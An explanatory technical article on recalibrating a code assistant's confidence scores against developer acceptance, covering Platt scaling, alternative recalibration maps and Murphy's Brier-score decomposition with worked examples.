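# Platt scaling of code-model confidence against developer acceptance: when one recalibration map fails

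## Code suggestions, model confidence and the meaning of calibration

A code assistant suggests code in an editor while a developer types. Its language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text it generates, and a simple formula combines these probabilities into one number, the model's confidence in the suggestion. A suggestion succeeds if the developer accepts it, which here means inserting it after the editor has shown it. Confidence is often far from the actual acceptance rate, even though it resembles a probability of success. Platt scaling is the standard correction. It uses past suggestions to fit a curve that converts each confidence into an estimate of how often suggestions with that confidence are accepted, without changing the model.

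### From keystroke to log entry

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, has described its completion system in enough detail to follow one suggestion from start to finish. Suppose a developer writing a Python function to average some numbers pauses on an empty line. A trigger first determines whether the editor calls the model. If it does, the editor gathers as context the code before and after the cursor and passages of similar code from other files in the project.

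*Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that receives this context. The model has 4 billion parameters, and its training included files with a piece cut out of the middle, which taught it to fill a gap using the text on both sides. It writes its suggestion one token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of either) at a time. A request typically takes 400 milliseconds, or 700 at busy times of day. The editor trims the suggestion to stay inside one block of code and shows it as grey text at the cursor.

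Most generated suggestions never reach the developer's screen. Some arrive after the developer has typed more and no longer fit the code around the cursor, and a filter may hide others. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), 31% of generated suggestions are shown and developers accept 31% of those, or roughly one in ten of all suggestions generated.

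Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, while pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the caret cancels it. The developer can also keep typing, which de Moor and colleagues do not count as a cancellation but still treat as a failure when they train their filters. So a developer who read the suggestion and judged it wrong can result in the same negative label as one who never looked at it.

In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) used editor logs that record a few hundred features of each event, including the developer's typing speed and details of the context, the model's run and the suggestion itself. They kept only suggestions that the editor had certainly displayed and the developer had then accepted or dismissed. Developers took only part of a suggestion in 0.059% of the records, so the outcome is effectively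 binary, coded 1 for acceptance and 0 for dismissal. The average frequency of acceptance, called the base rate, was 26%. It describes only displayed suggestions, and nobody knows how developers would have received the others.

### One number for a whole suggestion

The model produces a probability for each token, given the context and the tokens before it. Koohestani and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of these probabilities. For a suggestion of k tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₖ:

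confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k) = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / k]

Programs compute the second form, the exponential of the average log-probability, because multiplying many small numbers causes rounding errors.

Suppose the model completes the averaging function with `return total / count`, in four tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.20. The last probability is low because the model could as easily have written `n` or `len(items)`. The model's confidence in the completion is the fourth root of the product of the four probabilities. The product is 0.103, so the confidence is 0.57.

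Two other formulas are in use. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, tested the ordinary arithmetic mean of the token probabilities and the plain product, which is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. They react differently when the suggestion changes:

| Formula | The four tokens above | Last token at 0.02 instead of 0.20 | Eight tokens, the same four probabilities twice |
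|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Whole-sequence product | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as a suggestion gets longer, so a long suggestion gets a tiny score even if every token in it is fairly likely. The arithmetic and geometric means both correct for length, but one very unlikely token barely changes the arithmetic mean, while it can lower the geometric mean by almost half.

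None of the three is a probability of acceptance. A token probability estimates how likely a piece of text is to come next. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI code model, gave well-calibrated probabilities for single tokens, but a likely line of code may still be wrong. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 completed a method for clearing jobs from a list with an average token probability of 91%, and the line contained a known bug. Across thousands of line completions with an average above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. A low probability can also mislead, because it may only mean that several good continuations were available, as with `count` above.

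### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases given probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. Write Y for the outcome, 1 for accepted and 0 for dismissed. Confidence is then perfectly calibrated when

E[Y | confidence = p] = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where the left side is the average outcome among suggestions with confidence p. If that average falls below p the model is overconfident, and if it lies above p the model is underconfident.

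Calibration is usually illustrated with rain forecasts. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that an 80% chance of rain means it should rain on about 80% of a long run of days with that forecast. One dry day does not make the forecast wrong. Similarly, no single code suggestion can confirm or refute a model's calibration, because calibration is a property of a large collection of forecasts.

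Weather forecasters checked their probabilities this way decades before anyone did so for software. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed eight (53%) of the fifteen forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, as *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) recounts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities, where "reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated.

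### Scoring ten suggestions

Take ten displayed suggestions, three of which the developer accepted. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model give only three different confidences:

| Confidence | Suggestions | Accepted | Observed frequency | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.64 |

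A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted frequency. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The points (0.5, 0), (0.7, 0.25) and (0.9, 0.5) all lie far below it, which indicates overconfidence. Real confidences rarely repeat exactly, so people usually sort them into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and plot the averages within each bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number: the average gap between prediction and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, used it with ten bins. For the ten suggestions it is

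ECE = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.44.

The choice of confidence formula strongly affects ECE. Spiess and colleagues applied two formulas to the same GPT-3.5 line completions, with passing the tests as the outcome, and measured an ECE of 0.46 for the arithmetic mean and 0.15 for the whole-sequence product.

ECE also depends on how the forecasts are binned. If a bin contains some forecasts that are too high and others that are too low, the errors cancel and ECE does not detect them.

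Maximum calibration error uses the largest gap instead of the average. Here it is 0.50, from the bin at confidence 0.5, which holds two suggestions. If the developer had accepted exactly one of them, the bin's gap would have been zero and the maximum would have been 0.45 or less. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that a bin with a single case can determine the whole result.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and it doesn't require bins. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. An accepted suggestion with confidence 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and a dismissed one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The last column of the table adds up to 3.70, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.37.

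Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score because forecasters were gaming the older ones. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) he complained of forecasters "hedging", that is, announcing something other than what they believed because the scoring system rewarded it. The squared error removes the temptation. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected cost is

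q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and the forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest at p = q. Honesty is the best strategy.

A Brier score means little until one knows how hard the cases were. Skill supplies the comparison. It is the proportional improvement over a forecaster who gives the base rate r every time and whose Brier score is r(1 − r):

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (r(1 − r)).

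With three acceptances in ten, the reference score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the skill of the raw confidences is 1 − 0.37/0.21 = −0.76. Answering "30%" all ten times would have done much better. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, but forecasts can be useful at much lower values. Spiess and colleagues point out that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the journalism site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its predictions of World Cup matches.

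ECE and the Brier score are still the usual measures of calibration for code models, as in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026).

### Always predicting the base rate

The forecaster who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated by the definition above. All ten predictions land in one bin, where the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.30, so the ECE and the maximum calibration error are zero. However, the forecasts do not indicate which three suggestions the developer will accept.

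Compare a forecaster who keeps the model's three groups but replaces each confidence with the frequency observed in its group, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes 0.25 and 0.9 becomes 0.5:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.44 | 0.37 | −0.76 |
| Base rate every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Observed frequency of each group | 0 | 0.175 | 0.17 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but only one of them separates likely acceptances from unlikely ones. ECE doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether the stated probabilities match the frequencies. The Brier score depends on both that match and how well the forecaster separates the cases. The forecaster that separates them here uses numbers chosen in hindsight. On ten fresh suggestions the frequencies would differ, and its skill would probably shrink.

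In practice, the base-rate forecaster's ECE is close to zero rather than exactly zero, because the base rate has to be estimated from earlier data. If it predicts 26% based on one month's logs and developers accept 28% of suggestions the next month, its ECE is 0.02, which most people would call excellent, but its skill is slightly below zero.

Brier recognised this difficulty in 1950. His worked example has the same base rate, with rain on three of ten occasions. His forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. He summed the squared errors over both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure, so on today's scale the scores are 0.095 and 0.21 and the skill is about 0.55. He added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful. One also has to know how often the forecasts are near 0 or 1, since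 those are generally the ones people can act on.

Recalibrated confidence can have a much lower ECE than raw confidence and still fail to predict which suggestions developers will accept. In the JetBrains logs, Koohestani and colleagues found that Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.301 to 0.092 but left the skill at −0.015.

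## How Platt scaling works and when its curve is the right one

John Platt designed the method for support vector machines, classifiers that give each case a score. The sign of the score decides the class, and its size grows with the distance from the boundary between the classes. The score can be any number, so it isn't a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, left the classifier as it was and passed its score through a logistic curve, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between 0 and 1:

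p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here s is the score, a the slope and b the intercept. A function of this kind, which people fit after training to turn a score into a probability, is a recalibration map. The formula is easier to read in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. On that scale the curve is a straight line:

ln(p/(1−p)) = a·s + b

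The intercept moves every prediction up or down, and the slope sets how much the prediction changes with the score. If the slope is positive, the map is monotone, so a higher score always gets a higher probability.

### Fitting the slope and intercept

The curve should be fitted to scores with known outcomes from cases that were not used to train the classifier. Support vector machines give many of their training cases scores near +1 or −1, a pattern that new cases do not follow. One remedy is to keep 30% of the data out of training and fit the curve on that part. Another is to split the data into three parts, train on two, score the third, and rotate until every case has a score from a classifier that was not trained on it. A code assistant's logs mostly avoid the problem, because developers produce them after the language model is trained. The map still needs to be tested on suggestions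 that were not used to fit it.

Platt chose the slope and intercept by maximum likelihood, which means taking the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. This amounts to minimising the log loss,

−Σ [tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where tᵢ is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Log loss punishes confident mistakes harder than the Brier score does, and it is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of zero.

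With few data, the fitted curve can become far too steep. Platt therefore replaced the targets 1 and 0 with softer ones. If the fitting data contain N₊ positive and N₋ negative cases, the targets are

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positives and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negatives.

For the ten suggestions scored earlier, with three acceptances, they are 0.80 and 0.11. With a thousand acceptances the upper target is 0.999, and the softening hardly matters. Here are both fits to the ten suggestions, with the log-odds of the confidence as the score:

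| Confidence | Observed frequency | Fit with targets 1 and 0 | Fit with Platt's targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Slope | | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Intercept | | −2.46 | −1.71 |

Both fits correct most of the overconfidence, and the softer targets cut the slope by more than a third. In the fit with targets 1 and 0, the ten predictions average exactly 0.30, the base rate. This holds for any such fit with an intercept, because the average prediction equals the average outcome at the minimum of the log loss. So a Platt map fitted this way matches the overall frequency in its fitting data even when the curve has the wrong shape.

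*A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) identifies faults in Platt's published pseudocode for finding the minimum. A loop meant to sum the loss over all cases used the last case's target throughout. The search rule could stop short of the minimum. The code also computed 1 − p by subtraction, which loses nearly all accurate digits when p is close to 1. With a slope of 64 and a score of 1, an ordinary program returns exactly zero for 1 − p, and the logarithm then fails.

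Lin and colleagues also proved that the loss is convex in the two parameters, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. If the scores are not all equal, the best slope and intercept are unique. Their replacement algorithm starts from a flat curve near the base rate and uses Newton's method, which computes each step from the loss's gradient and curvature. If the full step doesn't lower the loss enough, the algorithm halves it until it does. They also rewrote the loss so that 1 − p never appears.

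They repaired the faulty loop in Platt's algorithm and compared it with this one on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. The two algorithms gave the same result on one dataset, but on the other Platt's averaged 589 numerical overflows and ended with a slightly higher loss (158.62 against 157.83). Their algorithm went into LIBSVM, a widely used package for support vector machines. If the solver is sound, a poor Platt map must come from the curve or the data.

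### Where the straight line comes from

Suppose the scores of accepted suggestions follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, those of dismissed suggestions a normal distribution with mean μ₀, and both have the same variance σ². Let r be the base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of acceptance at score s are the base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of the two densities at s. In logarithms,

ln(p/(1−p)) = ln(r/(1−r)) + [(s − μ₀)² − (s − μ₁)²] / (2σ²).

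The s² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line with

a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² and b = ln(r/(1−r)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2σ²).

*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives this derivation for equally common classes, where the base-rate term is zero. The slope is the difference between the mean scores of accepted and dismissed suggestions, divided by the variance. If the two means are equal, the slope is zero and every suggestion gets the base rate. Platt's curve is still exactly right in that case, but it can't distinguish between suggestions because the score carries no information about acceptance.

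The derivation of Platt scaling requires only that the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' score densities be a straight line in s. Textbook accounts often give a stricter assumption, normal scores with equal variance, as does *Random Forest Calibration* (2025). Platt thought the scores of support vector machines looked closer to exponential in each class, and two exponential densities also give a straight line. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that many other pairs of distributions lead to a logistic curve. So a histogram of confidences that looks nothing like a bell curve is not evidence against Platt scaling.

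Unequal variances are more serious. If accepted scores have variance σ₁² and dismissed scores σ₀², the s² terms no longer cancel. Berta and colleagues derive

ln(p/(1−p)) = q·s² + a·s + c, with q = 1/(2σ₀²) − 1/(2σ₁²) and a = μ₁/σ₁² − μ₀/σ₀²,

where c collects the terms that do not depend on s. A quadratic turns around at s = −a/(2q), so past that score the true probability moves in the opposite direction.

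Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let the score be the log-odds of the model's confidence, with a mean of 1.5 for accepted and 1.0 for dismissed suggestions and a base rate of 26%. In one case both groups have a standard deviation of 1. In the other, accepted scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and dismissed ones 1.2:

| Confidence | Score (log-odds) | True acceptance, equal spread | True acceptance, unequal spread |
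|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 24% | 30% |
| 0.87 | 1.9 | 33% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 46% | 27% |
| 0.98 | 4.0 | 58% | 8% |

With unequal spread, acceptance peaks at a confidence of 0.87. About a quarter of all suggestions lie above that point, where acceptance becomes less likely as confidence increases. Platt scaling cannot reproduce this rise and fall with any choice of slope and intercept.

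Platt knew of this behaviour and considered it a flaw in modelling the two classes with separate normal distributions. That view is reasonable for a support vector machine, where a case deeper inside the positive region should not be less likely to be positive. It is less obviously right for code, because a language model's confidence measures how predictable the text is, and the most predictable completions could be ones that a developer would type anyway.

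### Raw confidence or its log-odds

A support vector machine's score can take any value, as a normal distribution requires, whereas confidence lies between 0 and 1. One can put confidence into the logistic formula directly or convert it to log-odds first. Both methods are called Platt scaling, but they produce different curves.

The log-odds version can preserve a good forecast, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 return every confidence unchanged. With the intercept still at 0, a slope below 1 pulls predictions towards 0.5, which corrects a model whose probabilities are too extreme. Kull and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that receives the same calibrated piece of evidence k times and treats the copies as independent. The classifier multiplies the log-odds by k, and a slope of 1/k reverses this exactly.

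When a logistic curve is fitted to the raw confidence, no choice of slope and intercept leaves every confidence unchanged. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting curve has a slope of about 5.2 and turns a correct 1% into 7% and a correct 30% into 26%. More data does not fix this, as *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out, because none of the available curves is the right one. The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues notes that a probabilistic classifier's outputs need to be converted, for example to log-odds, before Platt scaling.

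Kull and colleagues found such damage when they fitted logistic curves to the raw probabilities of Adaboost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, on 41 public datasets. The curve helped most of the time, sometimes greatly. On a set of sonar signals, it reduced the log loss from 0.941 to 0.440. But on satellite images of land, the log loss rose from 0.041 to 0.053. The harm occurred mainly where the original probabilities were already good.

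For the ten suggestions, the two versions (fitted with targets 1 and 0) agree closely wherever there are data, and then part company:

| Confidence | Logistic curve on raw confidence | Logistic curve on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The raw version can't predict more than 0.70 here because confidence can't exceed 1, while the log-odds version's prediction approaches 1 as confidence does. If a model produces many confidences close to 1, the choice between the two versions can affect calibration error more than any part of the fitting procedure.

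Results for "Platt-scaled" code models are therefore comparable only if the studies state the formula and the input. A third possible input is the average log-probability of the tokens, from which programs compute confidence. A positive slope keeps the suggestions in the same order whichever input a study uses, so choosing a different input can't improve a poor ranking.

### Other recalibration maps

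Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed, starts from distributions that fit between 0 and 1. If confidences follow a beta distribution within each class, the same use of Bayes' theorem gives

ln(p/(1−p)) = a·ln s − b·ln(1−s) + c.

The map is Platt scaling on the log-odds when a = b, and it changes nothing when a = b = 1 and c = 0. When b = 0, it is a logistic curve on the average log-probability. If a and b differ, one end of the curve can bend more than the other, which is useful when, for example, a model is badly overconfident near 1 but accurate near 0. Ordinary logistic regression software can fit the map, with ln s and −ln(1−s) as the two inputs. If a or b comes out negative, Kull and colleagues suggest setting it to zero and fitting again, which keeps the map monotone.

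Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by one positive number and has no intercept. It is popular for neural networks with many classes, but it suits developer acceptance badly because it leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move a higher one below 0.5. All ten suggestions have a confidence of at least 0.5 and developers accepted three, so the best temperature scaling can do is assign each suggestion a 50% chance of acceptance.

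Isotonic regression uses no fixed formula and instead fits the best step function that never decreases. If two neighbouring groups have frequencies in the wrong order, it merges them and gives both their combined frequency. For the ten suggestions it returns exactly the observed frequencies, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. This is a weakness because it maps a raw confidence of 0.5 to 0, so the log loss is infinite if a developer accepts the next suggestion with that confidence.

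Histogram binning groups predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the observed acceptance rate in its bin. Unlike isotonic regression, it lets that rate fall as confidence rises, so it can fit a curve that changes direction.

| Map | Shape | Fitted numbers | Can it leave calibrated confidence unchanged? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Line through zero in log-odds | 1 | Yes | Cannot move a prediction across 50% |
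| Platt, raw confidence | S-curve | 2 | No | Can damage good probabilities |
| Platt, log-odds | Line in log-odds | 2 | Yes | Cannot bend or turn back |
| Beta calibration | S-curve, inverse S or lopsided | 3 | Yes | Cannot turn back |
| Quadratic scaling | Parabola in log-odds | 3 | Yes | Needs more data than a line |
| Isotonic regression | Rising staircase | One per step | Approximately, with much data | Overfits small samples, can output 0 or 1 |
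| Histogram binning | Any staircase | One per bin | Approximately, with many bins | Treats all cases in a bin alike |

Kull and colleagues calibrated seven kinds of classifier on 41 datasets. Beta calibration was significantly better than a logistic curve on raw probabilities for four of them, including logistic regression and a neural network. The two methods were about equal for support vector machines, whose probabilities cluster around 0.5, where an S-curve fits well. No other method was significantly better than beta calibration for any of the seven.

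Quadratic scaling, which adds the squared log-odds to Platt's line, is the direct remedy for unequal variances. Berta and colleagues tested it with seven models on 104 datasets, each split three ways, or 2,184 runs in all. The average changes relative to no recalibration were:

| Map | Change in Brier score | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (their version) | −0.0018 | −0.0142 |
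| Platt on log-odds | −0.0026 | −0.0154 |
| Quadratic scaling | −0.0034 | −0.0181 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.0025 | +0.0909 |

Quadratic scaling had a statistically significant advantage in log loss over every other method, but with few calibration data it did no better than the simpler maps. The absolute gains are small. Replacing the line with a parabola improved the Brier score by 0.0008 on average, which would add about 0.004 to the Brier skill score at a base rate of 26%. The runs varied widely, so a single dataset can gain much more.

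Using only two parameters is easiest to justify when data are scarce. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) argues that the best curve is often far from an S-shape, and that insisting on an S-shape does the most harm with large samples, where a flexible method could have learned the true shape. Editor logs with millions of suggestions are large samples of this kind.

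They also make a wrong curve easy to detect. One can fit Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning to the same suggestions and compare their Brier scores on fresh ones. If isotonic regression is clearly better than Platt scaling, the S-curve was wrong. If binning is clearly better than isotonic regression, acceptance probably falls as confidence rises over part of the range. If all three do only about as well as predicting the base rate for every suggestion, a better curve won't help. In the JetBrains logs, an ECE of 0.092 remained after Platt scaling. The right curve, fitted to that many suggestions, should leave an ECE near zero on further suggestions of the same kind, so the remaining error suggests either a wrong curve or a difference between the fitting and test data. One cannot tell which from the ECE alone.

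### What a finite sample can guarantee

All the arguments for Platt's curve assume something about the scores. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) studied what calibration is possible without such assumptions. They call a forecaster (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α, its prediction is within ε of the true frequency among cases with that prediction. A distribution-free method must achieve this for every data distribution and every scoring function, with ε shrinking to zero as the sample grows.

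Platt scaling, temperature scaling, beta calibration and any other map that gives different scores different probabilities all fail that test. If scores vary continuously, almost no two cases have the same score, so each predicted probability has only one outcome, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. The data therefore can't rule out an acceptance rate that jumps up and down between neighbouring confidences.

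A calibration guarantee of ±ε would give a confidence interval of width 2ε for the true frequency at each score. For continuous scores, Gupta and colleagues show that an interval valid under every distribution must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. For some distributions, the average width must therefore be at least 0.5 − α. With α = 0.1, ε can't go below 0.2, however many cases one collects. This is the worst case, and real acceptance rates probably change smoothly with confidence. Platt scaling may then work well, but someone has to check that the rates are smooth.

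Binning escapes the problem because many cases share each prediction. For B bins, with probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin is at most

√(2V·ln(3B/α)/N) + 3·ln(3B/α)/N,

where N is the number of cases in the bin and V the variance of their outcomes. With ten bins, α = 0.1 and an observed acceptance rate of 26%, a bin of 1,000 suggestions gives a margin of 6.4 percentage points, and a bin of 100,000 gives 0.5. Bins of equal width can leave some nearly empty, so Gupta and colleagues recommend choosing the boundaries on one part of the data so that the bins hold similar numbers, and measuring the frequencies on another part. The bound also requires independent cases from a single distribution. A run of suggestions to the same developer in the same file hardly meets that condition, so the real margins are wider.

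A compromise is to fit a parametric curve first and bin its output. According to Gupta and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2019) proved that this brings the calibration error close to the lowest that the chosen family of curves can reach. The worse the family fits, the weaker this guarantee is. Gupta and colleagues also cite results showing that binned estimates of ECE are too low for maps with continuous output, such as Platt scaling.

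### A benchmark from 2026

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested how often recalibration helps in practice. They ran 21 classifiers, from logistic regression to recent neural networks for tables, on 30 datasets with two classes. Each dataset went through five rounds of training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. They compared five recalibration methods. One was Venn–Abers prediction, which fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if it were positive and once as if it were negative, and combines the two answers. Another was Pearsonify, a recent package that builds intervals around predicted probabilities, which made the log loss markedly worse. The other three performed as follows, next to Venn–Abers:

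| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of runs with better log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% |
| Isotonic regression | Slight increase | Not stated |

Platt scaling lowered the log loss by almost a tenth on average but improved it in only half of the runs, so large gains on some badly calibrated models must have outweighed many small losses. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, and hurt CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. Isotonic regression did better on the Brier score, reducing it by 3.74% on average and improving it in 52.5% of runs, presumably because that score has no infinite penalties.

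Part of the harm may come from reduced training data rather than from the curves. Manokhin and Grønhaug held back some of the training data for calibration, so each recalibrated model learned from fewer examples than the original. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, and they ran no significance tests. Their formula for Platt scaling also uses the uncalibrated score directly, which would hurt accurate models most if those scores were probabilities. Calibrating a code assistant doesn't reduce its training data, because the language model stays the same and the logs are collected anyway.

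The base-rate forecaster, one of the 21 classifiers, had the best average rank on a binned calibration index related to ECE.

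## What a monotone map cannot change: ranking and resolution

A Brier score improves if the probabilities match the observed frequencies better, and also if they separate the cases better. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later studied forecasters' probabilities with Winkler, published a formula that keeps the two apart:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Recalibration can remove the miscalibration. It can't add resolution, and resolution limits how skilful the forecasts can become.

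### Murphy's three terms

Sort the suggestions into groups that share a prediction. Group k holds a share wₖ of all suggestions, its prediction is pₖ, and developers accept a fraction fₖ of it. With r for the base rate,

miscalibration = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ wₖ(fₖ − r)²

uncertainty = r(1 − r).

Resolution is large if developers accept some groups far more often than others. If they accept every group at the base rate, resolution is zero, and the predictions don't help identify which suggestions developers will accept. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate.

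Murphy's own derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets there by comparing three forecasts: the one issued, a recalibrated one that replaces each prediction with its group's frequency, and the base rate. Within a group every suggestion gets the same number c, and by the identity behind Brier's argument for honesty the mean squared error is (c − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging over the groups gives:

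- for the issued forecast (c = pₖ), miscalibration + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)
- for the recalibrated forecast (c = fₖ), Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)
- for the base rate (c = r), resolution + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ), which must equal r(1 − r).

Miscalibration is therefore how much worse the issued forecast scores than the recalibrated one, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the base rate. Eliminating the sum common to both differences gives Murphy's formula.

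The ten suggestions scored earlier form three groups, with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and acceptance rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Their resolution is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.035. The Platt map in this table is the one fitted to log-odds with targets 1 and 0:

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.195 | 0.035 | 0.210 | 0.370 | −0.76 |
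| After Platt scaling | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.15 |
| Observed frequency of each group | 0 | 0.035 | 0.210 | 0.175 | 0.17 |
| Base rate every time | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |

Platt scaling removed over 98% of the miscalibration and left the resolution exactly where it was. Putting Murphy's terms into the definition of skill gives

skill = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty,

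so a perfectly recalibrated forecast has a skill of resolution divided by uncertainty, here 0.035/0.21 = 0.17.

Because resolution squares the differences between groups, small differences add little to it. If developers accept 24%, 26% and 28% of three equally large groups, the highest skill that any recalibration can reach is 0.001. A skill of 0.05 at a base rate of 26% requires the groups' acceptance rates to have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

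### From ranking to a limit on skill

The general argument has five steps.

1. A strictly increasing map gives a higher score a higher probability, and it gives two suggestions the same probability only if their scores were equal. Platt scaling with a positive slope is such a map.
2. The ranking of the suggestions therefore stays the same, and so does any measure that depends only on the ranking.
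3. The groups stay the same too. Suggestions that shared a confidence now share a probability, and no others join them.
4. Resolution depends on the sizes of the groups, their acceptance rates and the base rate. The predictions don't appear in its formula, so changing them can't change it. The same goes for uncertainty.
5. Miscalibration is a sum of squares and can't fall below zero, so skill can't rise above resolution divided by uncertainty.

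The ROC curve is the best-known measure that depends only on the ranking. It plots the share of accepted suggestions above a threshold against the share of dismissed ones above it, as the threshold moves through the scores. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random accepted suggestion scores higher than a random dismissed one, counting ties as half. The ten suggestions make 21 such pairs. The accepted suggestion has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 7, so the AUC is 15.5/21 = 0.74, both before and after Platt scaling.

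Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove both parts of this argument in general. Any threshold on a monotonically recalibrated score selects the same cases as some threshold on the original score. Among all functions of the score, monotone or not, the one that returns the true frequency at each score has the lowest expected loss, so the limit on skill applies to every recalibration map, including histogram binning and quadratic scaling.

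A monotone map may fall well short of that limit, though. Take three equally large groups with evenly spaced scores and acceptance rates of 10%, 50% and 10%. The AUC is 0.5, the value for random guessing. Platt scaling fits a flat line that predicts 23% for every group and has zero skill, while histogram binning could reach a skill of 0.20. So neither an AUC near 0.5 nor a failed Platt map proves that a score is useless.

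If acceptance instead falls steadily as confidence rises, Platt scaling can correct for this by fitting a negative slope. This reverses the ranking, which turns an AUC of 0.4 into 0.6 but leaves the resolution unchanged.

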